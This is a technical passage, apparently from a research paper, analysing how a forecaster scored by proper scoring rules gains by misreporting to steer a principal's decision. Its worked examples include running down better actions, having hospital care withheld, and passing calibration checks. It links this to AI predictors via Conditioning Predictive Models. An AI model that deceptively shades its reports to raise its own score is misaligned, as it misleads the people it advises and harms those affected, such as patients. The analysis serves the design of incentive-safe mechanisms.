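The three rules can disagree if the principal chooses at random. Suppose one report leads the principal to take an action with a 90 per cent chance of success, while another leads to a 60 per cent chance of an action whose outcome is certain and a 40 per cent chance of a coin toss. On the common scale, the random choice is worth 0.6 under every rule, before any penalty for misreporting. The action with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth 0.53 under the log rule, 0.64 under the Brier rule and 0.68 under the spherical rule. A forecaster would therefore prefer the random choice under the log rule, but the 90 per cent action under the Brier or spherical rule.

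With three or more outcomes, the rules can disagree even about actions that the principal takes for sure. The Brier and spherical rules still agree with each other, because under both of them G rises with the sum of squared probabilities. The log rule uses a different sum. Suppose that the company is considering a geothermal plant and a biomass plant, and the forecaster has these beliefs:

| | Geothermal | Biomass |
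|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0 | 0.7 |
| Breaking even | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| G, log | −0.693 | −0.819 |
| G, full Brier | −0.500 | −0.465 |
| G, spherical | 0.707 | 0.731 |

An honest forecaster expects a higher log score for the geothermal plant, which cannot make a profit, but a higher Brier or spherical score for the biomass plant, which probably will. This does not make the Brier rule safer, because the biomass plant would have the same advantage under the Brier and spherical rules if its 0.7 chance of a profit were a 0.7 chance of a loss.

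The geothermal plant has the higher G under the log rule because the forecaster can rule out one of its outcomes completely. Unlikely outcomes lower G under the log rule by a lot relative to their probability. If the geothermal plant had a 4 per cent chance of profit and a 48 per cent chance each of breaking even and of making a loss, its G would fall to −0.833, and the biomass plant would have the higher G under all three rules.

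The log and Brier rules are two points on a continuous range. Du describes a power family of scoring rules with an exponent α greater than 1, for which G is the sum of the probabilities, each raised to the power α. An α of 2 gives the full Brier rule, apart from a constant. As α falls towards 1, the rule approaches the log rule, after rescaling. The ranking of the geothermal and biomass plants changes at an α of about 1.58. The spherical rule belongs to another family that takes the α-th root of the same sum, so the two families rank actions identically when they use the same α.

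### When all symmetric rules agree

Every symmetric strictly proper rule ranks two actions the same way if one majorizes the other. To check this, one sorts each action's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds them up one at a time. One action majorizes another if its running total is at least as high at every step. Volodina, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Majorisation as a theory for uncertainty*, propose majorization as the definition of one distribution being less uncertain than another.

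For example, the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has running totals of 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has running totals of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) majorizes it. The two plants, however, have these totals:

| | Most likely outcome | Two most likely | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geothermal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Biomass | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |

The biomass plant is ahead after one outcome and the geothermal plant is ahead after two, so neither majorizes the other.

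Moving probability from a more likely outcome to a less likely one, by less than the difference between them, makes a forecast more even. One forecast majorizes another exactly when a series of such transfers, with relabelling if necessary, turns it into the other. Starting from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), moving 0.1 from the first outcome to the second gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and then moving 0.1 from the first to the third gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Transfers cannot turn the geothermal plant's forecast into the biomass plant's, because they cannot raise the highest probability, and they cannot do the reverse, because they cannot reduce the lowest probability to zero.

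Each transfer lowers G under every symmetric strictly proper rule. The forecast after the transfer is a mixture of the original forecast and a copy with the two outcomes' probabilities swapped. The original and the copy have the same G by symmetry, so their mixture has a lower G by strict convexity. Resin (2023) states the general result in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*. If one forecast majorizes another and the two are not just relabellings of each other, the first has lower generalized entropy, and therefore higher G, under every symmetric strictly proper rule.

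The converse also holds. Volodina and colleagues report that one distribution majorizes another if, for every continuous convex function, applying the function to each probability and adding the results gives the first distribution a higher total. So if neither of two actions has an outcome distribution that majorizes the other's, one convex function gives the first action the higher total and another gives it to the second. Resin proves that every symmetric convex G belongs to some symmetric proper scoring rule, and adding a small enough multiple of the sum of squares to G makes the rule strictly proper without changing how it ranks the two actions. A designer can therefore find one symmetric strictly proper rule that favours the first action and another that favours the second.

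A principal can use majorization to see how much depends on the choice of rule. If one action's outcome distribution majorizes all the others, a forecaster scored by any symmetric strictly proper rule expects its highest honest score from that action. This is always true of an action whose outcome is certain. If no action majorizes all the others, the forecaster's preferred action may change with the rule, and Volodina and colleagues would say that no action can be called the least uncertain until someone specifies the kind of uncertainty.

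Majorization and symmetric rules ignore how far apart the outcomes are. The continuous ranked probability score takes distance into account, so it can reverse a ranking on which the symmetric rules agree. Suppose a plant has an even chance of receiving a subsidy. Its profit is normally distributed around $100 million with the subsidy and around zero without it, with a standard deviation of $1 million in each case. A wind farm's profit follows a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 million. For a rule that ignores distance, the plant's forecast is as concentrated as one normal distribution with a standard deviation of $2 million. Its expected log score is −2.11, against −3.72 for the wind farm. But the plant's two likely profits are $100 million apart, so its expected continuous ranked probability score is −25.3, against −5.6 for the wind farm. An adviser would therefore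 prefer the company to build the plant if scored by the log rule, but the wind farm if scored by the continuous ranked probability score.

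## How does a forecaster turn a higher score into a changed decision?

A forecaster does not choose the action, so its reports are its only way to get the principal to take the action with the highest honest expected score. Misreporting forecasts to change the principal's choice is called steering. Under the max rule, a forecaster can steer either by understating the better actions' chances of success or by overstating those of the action it prefers. Understating does not lower the forecaster's expected score, because the principal never sees what a rejected action would have led to. Overstating does lower it, because the principal takes that action and scores the false forecast.

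### A coin toss against a likely failure

The standard example comes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). A forecaster believes that one action has a 0.5 chance of success and another has a 0.25 chance. If it reports this honestly, the principal takes the first action. If it reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the principal takes the second. The second action is half as likely to succeed, but its outcome is more predictable, so the forecaster expects a higher score under all three rules:

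| | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, principal takes the first action | −0.6931 | −0.2500 | 0.7071 |
| False report, principal takes the second action | −0.5623 | −0.1875 | 0.7906 |
| Gain | 0.1308 | 0.0625 | 0.0835 |

The last row is the score gap, which is the difference in G between the action the forecaster steers the decision to and the action an honest report would lead to.

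Othman and Sandholm report the two log scores as about 0.7 and 0.756 because they use base-10 logarithms and add one. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) repeats the example with the plain log score, and Boeken and colleagues repeat it with the Brier score.

The false report lowers the principal's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25 and improves the forecaster's score by only 0.0625 Brier points. A forecaster that aims only to maximize its score would make the same report even if the gain were a thousandth of a point.

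### Running down the better action

The forecaster's expected score is G minus the divergence, and both depend only on the action the principal takes. In the example, that is the second action, whose forecast of 0.25 is honest, so the divergence is zero. The forecaster could have reported any chance below 0.25 for the first action with the same result. Even reporting zero under the log rule wouldn't risk a score of minus infinity, because the principal won't take the first action and its forecast won't be scored.

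The forecaster can get an expected score equal to the highest G by reporting honestly on the action with that G and giving every other action a lower chance of success. No other strategy does better, because whatever the forecaster reports, the principal takes some action, and the forecaster can expect at most that action's G. With ten actions, this strategy may require lying about as many as nine of them.

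The one complication is an action that is certain to fail. The forecaster cannot rank it above the alternatives while reporting its true chance of zero, because no alternative can have a chance below zero. It can instead report 0.01 for the certain failure and zero for the better action. Under the Brier rule, this exaggeration worsens the score by 0.0001, while a certain failure scores 0.25 better than a coin toss.

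Boeken and colleagues describe the same strategy in road traffic. Suppose jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can announce that Route A will be terribly congested, so that all drivers take Route B, and then give an accurate forecast for Route B. Nobody learns how Route A would have been with its usual traffic, so the forecaster is not penalized for the false warning. Hudson gives a hospital example in which the forecaster disparages extra care for very ill patients.

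### Talking up the predictable action

Understating the better action's chance of success is riskier if the principal has other evidence about that action, such as results from similar plants, and would notice a forecast that was far too low. The forecaster might then report honestly on the better action and exaggerate the more predictable action's chance of success.

Let p be the better action's chance of success and q the lower chance of the action that the forecaster prefers. To change the decision, the forecaster has to report a chance for its preferred action just above p. Write s₁(p) for the score that a report of p earns after a success and s₀(p) for the score it earns after a failure. Ignoring the tiny amount by which the report must exceed p, the expected scores are:

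- honest report: p s₁(p) + (1 − p) s₀(p)
- talking up: q s₁(p) + (1 − q) s₀(p)

The two lines contain the same pair of scores and differ only in how likely each score is. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from talking up:

(q − p) × (s₁(p) − s₀(p)).

Since q is less than p, the first factor is negative. Talking up therefore raises the expected score only if the second factor is also negative, meaning that a report of p scores higher after a failure than after a success. Under a symmetric strictly proper rule, this is true only when p is below 1/2. For example, a forecaster who reports a 40 per cent chance of success scores higher if the action fails. If the action's true chance of success is 10 per cent, it fails more often, so the same report gets the higher score more often.

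The table gives the gains under the Brier rule for three pairs of actions.

| Better action | Preferred action | Gain from running down | Gain from talking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1625 | −0.26 |

The two gains differ by the divergence, (p − q)². In Othman and Sandholm's example, the divergence equals the score gap, so the forecaster gains nothing by talking up. For the first pair, the forecaster also gains by talking up under the log rule (by 0.122) and the spherical rule (by 0.083).

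Talking up an action is therefore dangerous by itself only when every available action will probably fail. If the best action will probably succeed, and the principal can ensure that the forecast for that action is honest, a forecaster scored by a symmetric rule gains nothing by steering the decision.

### The same moves in a decision market

A trader in a decision market earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. If the trader reports honestly on the action that the principal takes, the expected improvement is the divergence between the trader's belief and the previous forecast. G cancels out because it is part of both scores. The trader therefore wants the principal to take the action that the market is most wrong about, which need not be the most predictable one.

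Chen and colleagues give an example in which the market puts solar's chance of profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the report left the wind forecast unchanged. If the trader instead reports that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to earn 2/9, on the full Brier scale, for correcting the solar forecast.

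Traders can also gain by overstating an action's chance of success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives two actions chances of 0.8 and 0.3, and a trader agrees with the first forecast but believes the second should be 0.75. Raising the second forecast to 0.75 earns the trader nothing, because the principal still takes the first action. Raising it to 0.81 makes the principal take the second action, and the trader's expected gain is 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20 (the paper prints 0.15). A later trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by restoring the honest forecast of 0.75, so the false forecast may remain.

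### No payment secures honesty about every action

Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 1 limits what the principal can achieve by changing the scoring formula to prevent steering. If the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that a given table of forecasts always leads to the same action, no scoring rule, even one that scores the whole table, makes honesty about every action strictly better than every other report.

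To see why, take two tables that lead the principal to the same action and give it the same chance of success, but differ on another action, such as (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.2) under the max rule. Suppose one forecaster believes the first table and another believes the second. Both give the first action a 0.5 chance of success, and the principal would take that action under either report, so the forecasters agree on the expected score from reporting each table. If honesty were strictly best, the first forecaster would expect a higher score from the first table and the second forecaster would expect a higher score from the second, which contradicts their agreement on both expected scores.

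Every deterministic rule has a pair of tables like this. Suppose there are two actions, each with three possible chances of success, which makes nine tables. If there were no such pair, each chance for the first action could appear in only one table that led to that action, so at most three tables could lead to it. The same limit applies to the second action, so at least three tables would lead to no action, which is impossible. The same argument works for more actions if each has enough possible chances.

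Chen and Kash extend the result to some decision rules that involve chance. No scoring rule makes full honesty strictly best if the principal sometimes gives an action zero probability of being chosen and the forecast for that action can change without affecting any action's probability. Chen and colleagues explain that experts have "no incentive to be accurate on actions that are never tested".

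The comparison of the two forecasters also shows that if honesty only has to be as good as any other report, the two tables must have the same expected score. The principal therefore cannot deter running down by, say, deducting points for a very low forecast on a rejected action, because a forecaster who honestly held that low opinion would do better by reporting a higher one.

### What the max rule requires of a scoring rule

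Since the principal can't ensure full honesty, they might settle for a weaker guarantee. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper if an honest table is among the forecaster's best reports and every best report is honest about the action the principal takes. Chen and Kash adjust Othman and Sandholm's original definition to allow for ties. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the forecaster has a strict incentive for observational correctness but only a weak incentive for counterfactual correctness.

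Othman and Sandholm prove in Theorem 5 that, under the max rule, a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule must have a G that rises with the chance of success. Suppose G were higher at some chance q than at a larger chance p. A forecaster with one action at each chance could understate the better action's chance so that the other is chosen, and gain the difference in G. Honest reporting would then not be among its best options, so G can never fall as the chance of success rises. G also cannot stay level. If the forecaster reports that every other action is hopeless, the remaining action is an ordinary forecasting problem, so its score must be strictly proper. Its G is therefore strictly convex and has no flat stretches.

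A strictly proper score with a rising G is also sufficient. Whichever action the principal takes, the forecaster's expected score is at most G for that action, and G is highest for the action most likely to succeed. The forecaster and the principal therefore prefer the same action.

It follows that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule (Theorem 6). Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecaster expects the same score for a 10 per cent chance of success as for a 90 per cent chance, so G cannot increase over the whole range of probabilities from zero to one. This rules out the log, Brier and spherical rules. Othman and Sandholm's solution is an asymmetric rule that gives extra score for success.

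As Hudson notes, a symmetric rule is appealing because the designer does not have to say which outcomes are better. But the max rule needs a forecaster with a stake in success, which a symmetric rule cannot provide. The result still limits newer designs. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on mechanisms for natural-language advice, cites it for the case where the principal always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action.

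Chen and Kash show how to build a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule for several decision rules, including one they call strange, which takes the action whose chance of success is farthest from 0.5. For this decision rule, they start from the function (p − 0.5)², which is the Brier rule's G plus 0.25. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty if the principal wants the most predictable action. If the principal follows the max rule instead, a forecaster scored this way still steers towards the most predictable action.

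### When even the tested forecast is wrong

Under the max rule, a forecaster that understates the better action's chance still reports honestly on the action that the principal takes. Boeken and colleagues show that under other decision rules, the forecaster can gain by misreporting that action too. They keep the chances of 0.5 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, but the principal now takes the second action only if the forecast for the first is at most 0.4 and the forecast for the second is at least 0.4. An honest report leads to the first action and an expected Brier score of −0.25. A report of 0.4 for both is wrong about each action, but it leads to the second action and a higher expected score of −0.1875 − 0.0225 = −0.21.

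Their general theorem uses the same idea. Suppose one action is hard to predict and another is easy, and the principal takes the easy one only after receiving a particular, slightly wrong forecast for it. Otherwise the principal takes the hard one. An honest forecaster gets the G of the hard action, while one who gives the wrong forecast gets the G of the easy action, minus a small divergence. If the divergence is smaller than the gap between the two G values, the forecaster expects a higher score from lying about the easy action. Such actions and forecasts exist under the log, Brier and spherical rules, so none of these rules can guarantee an honest forecast for the action taken when there are no limits on how the principal might use the forecasts.

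Adding some randomness does not solve the problem. In a variant of the example, the principal picks between the two actions at random a third of the time and otherwise applies the rule with the 0.4 thresholds, so each action always has some chance of being tested. The honest report has an expected score of about −0.24, compared with about −0.22 for reporting 0.4 for both actions. Ordinary scoring still rewards the false report because the report still changes how often the principal takes each action.

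The decision rules in this proof are contrived, and a principal would have no good reason to adopt one. The theorem applies to a scoring rule that has to work however people respond to the forecasts. A principal who commits to a sensible decision rule can choose a scoring rule to match it, and Boeken and colleagues construct some of these scoring rules. This is less realistic for a public forecast, such as the traffic warning, because nobody sets a decision rule for all the drivers.

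### Why a calibration record cannot reveal running down

Suppose a principal faces Othman and Sandholm's choice 1,000 times, with a new pair of actions each time. A steering adviser always reports 0.2 and 0.25, so the principal always takes the second action, which succeeds about 250 times. That matches the forecast of 0.25, so the adviser's record shows almost perfect calibration. The false forecasts of 0.2 all concern actions that the principal rejected, so they never enter the record.

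An honest adviser would also have been well calibrated, and would have led the principal to about 500 successes. But the honest adviser's average Brier score would have been worse, at about −0.25 against −0.1875 for the steering adviser. A principal who hired advisers based on their past scores would therefore choose the steering adviser, who had halved the number of successes.

More data of the same kind doesn't help the principal catch the adviser, because each new decision tests only the forecast for the chosen action, which the adviser has kept honest. The principal needs evidence about the rejected actions, for example from another company that took them.

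Talking up an action's chance of success leaves evidence in the outcomes. If an adviser reports 0.4 for actions that really have a 0.1 chance of success, the principal should expect 8 successes in 20 decisions but will see about 2. If the forecasts were honest, 2 or fewer successes would occur in less than one in 200 runs of 20 decisions.

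## Which sets of actions create the incentive, and how large can the gain be?

When there are two outcomes, the scoring rule is symmetric and strictly proper, and the principal uses the max rule, a forecaster gains by steering exactly when some action is closer to certain failure than the best action is to certain success. For example, if the best action has a 70 per cent chance of success, any action with a chance below 30 per cent creates the incentive. The forecaster's gain can be less than a hundredth of a Brier point even when the principal loses most of its chance of success, so it is a poor measure of the damage.

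### Only the best and the worst action matter

Let M be the highest chance of success among the available actions and m the lowest. An honest report leads the principal to choose the action with chance M. Under a symmetric rule, G rises with the distance from one half, so the action with the highest G is always the best or the worst one. The forecaster can gain from misreporting only when it is the worst one, and then steers the principal to that action.

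The worst action has the higher G when m is less than 1 − M, or in other words when M + m is less than one. (If all the actions have the same chance, there is nothing to steer between.) Under the Brier rule the gain is

M(1 − M) − m(1 − m) = (M − m)(1 − M − m).

The factor M − m is how much the principal's chance of success drops. The other factor is how far the sum of the two chances falls short of one.

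| Best action | Worst action | Forecaster's gain (Brier) | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | none | none |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The energy company's solar and wind plants have chances of profit of 2/3 and 2/5. These add up to slightly more than one, so an adviser has no reason to lie about them. If the company also considers a tidal plant with a 2 per cent chance of profit, the adviser can gain 0.203 in expected score by steering the company to it, which lowers the company's chance of profit by 0.647. The company would never build the tidal plant on honest advice, but having it on the list is enough to make the advice about solar unreliable.

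If every action has at least a one-half chance of success, the best action is also the most predictable, and the forecaster has no incentive to steer the principal away from it. A principal who can rule out unlikely actions by some other means therefore gets some protection. If no action has a chance below f, where f is less than one half, the Brier gain from steering is at most (½ − f)². Othman and Sandholm's pair of actions, with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, reaches this limit. With a floor of 0.4, the gain is at most 0.01, but the principal could still lose almost 0.2 in success probability.

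All this assumes that the principal sees only the outcome of the action it takes. But an organiser who must hold an outdoor concert on either Saturday or Sunday will know the weather on both days, whichever one they pick. If they score both forecasts, no set of probabilities creates the incentive.

### The hospital

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because any forecast above 70 per cent leads to extra care and a 20 per cent death rate, while any other forecast leads to a 90 per cent death rate. A forecaster that maximizes its score predicts exactly 70 per cent, which is as close as it can get to 90 without triggering the extra care.

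Asking for two forecasts, one for patients given extra care and one for patients without it, gives the question a correct answer, but the patients are no better off. The forecaster reports the true 90 per cent for patients without extra care and a higher figure for patients with it. The unit concludes that extra care is useless, withholds it, and finds that the 90 per cent forecast was accurate.

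| | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, extra care, 20% die | −0.500 | −0.160 | 0.825 |
| False report, no extra care, 90% die | −0.325 | −0.090 | 0.906 |
| Gain | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.081 |

The false report leads to 70 additional deaths for every 100 patients. The gain is between 0.25 and 0.28 under all three rules, on the common scale where an honest forecaster expects 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certainty.

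The survival chances here, 0.8 and 0.1, add up to 0.9, so the case only just meets the condition that the sum be below 1. If the patients had a 75 per cent chance of dying without extra care, the sum would be 1.05 and the forecaster would report honestly. With a 20 per cent death rate under extra care, the incentive affects only patients who would die more than 80 per cent of the time without extra care, and these are the patients it helps most.

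The forecaster's recommendation also depends on how effective the care is. The forecaster would recommend care that cut the death rate from 90 to 9 per cent. If the care cut the rate only to 11 per cent, the forecaster would gain 0.0079 Brier points by having it withheld, and 79 more patients in every 100 would die.

### Adding an action with a sure result

Most real decisions include an option to cancel the project or leave things as they are. If the result of that option is certain, a forecaster who steers the principal to it gains the whole generalized entropy of the best action.

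Chen and Kash allow for more than two outcomes and a principal who assigns a value to each. Suppose a company values a profit at 1, breaking even at 0 and a loss at −1. It can go ahead with a project that has a 70 per cent chance of profit and a 30 per cent chance of loss, or it can cancel and break even for certain. The project is worth 0.4 on average. If an adviser claims that the chance of profit is only 40 per cent, the project appears to be worth −0.2, so the company cancels. The adviser then gets the best possible score, having forecast that the company would break even if it cancelled.

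In a list with only success and failure, cancelling counts as a certain failure. The adviser then has to overstate its chance of success by a sliver to get it chosen, as the previous section explained, and this costs a negligible amount. The gains, with the Brier score in its one-number form, are:

| Best action's chance of success | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.293 |
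| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.238 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The principal's loss is the full probability in the left-hand column. As the best action's chance of success rises above one half, the forecaster gains less from having it cancelled and the principal loses more. The incentive disappears completely only when the best action is certain to succeed.

With action-conditional forecasts, a principal that tries to protect itself by refusing to act on a poor forecast can become easier to steer. If it acts only when some action has a reported chance above one half, it has added doing nothing to the list of actions. A forecaster who wants the sure result of doing nothing then only has to report a low chance for everything else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which examines the risks of using AI systems as predictors,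 considers a similar safeguard, that people would not carry out a plan if they were told it would end in catastrophe. It argues that the predictor would then look for predictable futures that seem good to the people reading the prediction.

### How the number of actions matters

A longer list of actions makes it more likely that the principal can find a good one, but also that the forecaster can find a bad one with a predictable outcome. To compare these effects, suppose there are k actions whose probabilities of success are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Only the forecaster knows these probabilities.

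A conflict arises when M + m is less than one. Replacing every chance p with 1 − p changes M + m to 2 − (M + m), so a sum below one becomes a sum above one. Under the uniform assumption, the original list and its replacement are equally likely, so the chance of a conflict is 1/2 for every k of two or more.

For the size of the gain, let R = M − m be the gap between the best and worst actions. Once R is fixed, m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − R. The other factor in the Brier gain, 1 − M − m, equals 1 − R − 2m, so it is spread evenly between −(1 − R) and 1 − R. It is positive half the time, and then averages (1 − R)/2. For a given R, this makes

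- the expected gain R × ½ × (1 − R)/2 = R(1 − R)/4
- the principal's expected loss R/2.

The remaining step is to average over R. The k chances divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps, each with the same average length, and R covers k − 1 of them. Its average is therefore (k − 1)/(k + 1). Its probability density is k(k − 1)R^(k−2)(1 − R), which gives R(1 − R) an average of 2(k − 1)/((k + 1)(k + 2)). The results are

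- expected gain: (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)(k + 2))
- expected loss: (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)).

| Number of actions | Expected gain (Brier) | Expected loss in chance of success | Success with honest advice | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.409 | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.480 | 0.980 | 0.5 |

The gain is largest, at 0.05, with three or four actions and shrinks with more. With 50 actions, the best is nearly certain to succeed and the worst is nearly certain to fail, so the forecaster has little reason to care which one the principal takes. But the loss keeps growing, because the gap between the best and worst actions' chances of success approaches its maximum. With k actions, the expected gain is 1/(k + 2) of the expected loss, or 1/4 for two actions and 1/52 for 50.

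The last column is the same in every row because the forecaster always steers the principal to the action whose probability of success is furthest from one half, and that action is as likely to be very bad as very good. The principal therefore succeeds half the time, as it would by ignoring the forecaster and choosing at random, and loses all the benefit of a longer list.

The losses are the same under any symmetric strictly proper rule, since all such rules favour the same action when there are two outcomes. The exact figures depend on the uniform assumption. There would be no conflict if every action's chance of success lay between 0.5 and 1. If the chances were uniform between 0 and 0.5, there would always be a conflict, and the expected Brier gain with k actions would be (k − 1)/(4(k + 1)). This gain rises from 0.083 for two actions to 0.240 for 50, because the best action's chance approaches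 0.5 while the worst action's approaches 0.

### Splitting an outcome can reverse the ranking

The principal also decides how finely to describe the outcomes, and this can matter as much as the list of actions. Suppose one plant has a 95 per cent chance of profit and another has an 80 per cent chance. If the only outcomes are profit and failure, the better plant is also the more predictable. Suppose instead that the company divides profit into ten bands and asks for the probability of each. If there is a profit, the forecaster considers every band equally likely for both plants.

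| Outcome list | Chance of profit | Log | Full Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, failure | 0.95 | −0.199 | −0.095 | 0.951 |
| Profit, failure | 0.80 | −0.500 | −0.320 | 0.825 |
| Ten bands of profit, failure | 0.95 | −2.386 | −0.907 | 0.305 |
| Ten bands of profit, failure | 0.80 | −2.342 | −0.896 | 0.322 |

With ten bands, the worse plant has the higher G under all three rules, even though the plants themselves haven't changed. The forecaster must now also predict which band a profit will fall in, and the better plant makes a profit more often. Under the log rule, splitting success into n equally likely forms lowers G by p ln n, where p is the chance of success, as if each success lost ln n points. For these two plants, the ranking changes under all three rules once there are eight bands.

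The condition for a conflict also changes, because a symmetric rule gives the lowest G when all the listed outcomes are equally likely. With ten forms of success and one of failure, that happens at a 10/11 chance of success, about 91 per cent. Below that point, G rises as success becomes less likely, so it is no longer enough for every action to succeed at least half the time. Steering is ruled out if every action succeeds at least 10/11 of the time.

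This helps to explain a remark in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", which Hudson repeats as a worst case for predictors that influence outcomes. The remark is true when the list of possible outcomes includes what a living person does, because death is then a single entry while life is split into thousands, for where the person goes, what they say and what they buy. Under the log rule, each doubling of the number of equally likely things a living person might do lowers G by 0.693 if survival is certain and leaves G unchanged if death is certain. The remark isn't generally true when the only entries are alive and dead, since a patient with a 95 per cent chance of survival is exactly as predictable as one with a 5 per cent chance.

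The hospital example shows how much the description of outcomes can matter. The table gives the honest expected log score when survival or death is split into ten equally likely outcomes, such as lengths of recovery or causes of death.

| Outcome list | Extra care | No extra care | Gain from withholding care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, death | −0.500 | −0.325 | 0.175 |
| Ten forms of survival, death | −2.342 | −0.555 | 1.787 |
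| Survival, ten forms of death | −0.961 | −2.397 | none |

If a hospital asks for more detail about how patients recover, the forecaster's incentive to have care withheld becomes ten times as large. Asking for more detail about how patients die removes the incentive, but only while the forecaster cannot tell which cause of death to expect. If all the patients without extra care would die of the same predictable cause, the forecaster would again prefer to have care withheld.

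When the outcomes are quantities, splitting them has much less effect on a score that takes account of distance. One such score is the energy score, which Boeken and colleagues use for numerical outcomes and which is the same as the continuous ranked probability score for a single number. Suppose a failed plant earns nothing and a successful one earns $100 million. After the company splits profit into bands, a successful plant earns one of ten amounts from $100 million to $100.9 million. In millions of dollars, G goes from −4.8 to −4.9 for the better plant and from −16.0 to −16.2 for the worse one. The forecaster prefers the better plant either way, because the ten new outcomes are so close together.

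### Actions that leave part of the choice open

A coarse list of actions causes a different problem, because the forecast can then also influence how the chosen action is carried out. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap.

Suppose the diner would enjoy the cheap dish 10 per cent of the time and the expensive one 60 per cent of the time, and orders the expensive one only if the forecast for the restaurant is favourable. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 60 per cent are both accurate, because each leads the diner to order the dish with that chance of being enjoyed. The forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.09 from the lower forecast and −0.24 from the higher one. It can therefore get a better expected score by giving the accurate forecast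 that leads the diner to the worse dish.

The diner can prevent this by asking about each dish separately, which leaves no further choice for the forecast to influence. But the list then grows from a few restaurants to dozens of dishes, some of which may be almost certain to disappoint. In the uniform example above, lengthening the list increased the principal's loss. Specifying the actions more finely makes the meaning of each forecast clearer, but the forecaster can still lie about which dish is best.

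### Do cautious principals want the same thing?

Principals often like predictable results too. Investors accept lower average returns in exchange for less risk, and patients may turn down a risky operation. Some principals might therefore welcome the forecaster's bias if its only effect were to make decisions more cautious.

The two preferences overlap. In Hudson's simulations, with eight actions and eight outcomes, the actions the principal valued more tended to have more extreme distributions, and so led to higher accuracy scores. The uniform example shows the same tendency. The best of ten actions has an average G of −0.076 under the Brier rule, compared with −0.167 for an action picked at random. But the most predictable of the ten has an average of −0.042, and half the time it is the worst action.

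With only two outcomes, the principal's risk aversion doesn't affect which action it should choose. A principal who prefers success to failure will prefer a higher chance of success, however much it dislikes risk. It would not exchange a coin toss between success and failure for certain failure, the exchange that benefits the forecaster most.

With more outcomes, a cautious principal will give up a limited amount of average value for certainty. Suppose an investment is equally likely to return nothing or $100,000. Its average return is $50,000, but a principal who values money by its square root considers it only as good as a sure $25,000. Both this principal and the forecaster would prefer a sure $40,000 to the investment. If the sure amount is $10,000, the principal prefers the investment, but the forecaster still prefers the sure amount. The forecaster's gain under the log rule is 0.693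 in both cases, and would be the same if the sure amount were zero.

Hudson's model lets the principal rank outcome distributions in any complete and consistent order, including cautious ones. A symmetric rule cannot match such an order if the principal cares which outcome occurs. Swapping the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes leaves G unchanged, even when the swap turns a near-certain success into a near-certain disaster, which a cautious principal would strongly object to.

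A forecaster may even steer towards the kind of risk that a cautious principal most wants to avoid. Suppose one project will earn either $100,000 or $101,000, with equal chances. Another has a 95 per cent chance of earning $100,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 million. A cautious principal would choose the first, but the forecaster's expected log score is −0.693 for that project and −0.199 for the dangerous one, because the log score does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the safe project does better, with an expected score of −0.25 against −52.25 in thousands of dollars. But an honest forecast for a project that was certain to lose $1 million would also get a perfect score of zero under this rule.

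## How far does a forecaster tilt its reports when the decision responds gradually?

If the chance of each action changes smoothly with the reports, a forecaster gains by shading them whenever two actions have different expected scores under honest reporting, because a slightly false report barely reduces its accuracy score. The best tilt is small when the principal responds weakly, but when the principal responds strongly, the best report can jump from mild shading to giving the better action almost no chance of success.

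Let A and B be two actions with true chances of success q_A and q_B and reported chances r_A and r_B, and let B have the higher G. The principal takes B with probability

π = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r_B − r_A))).

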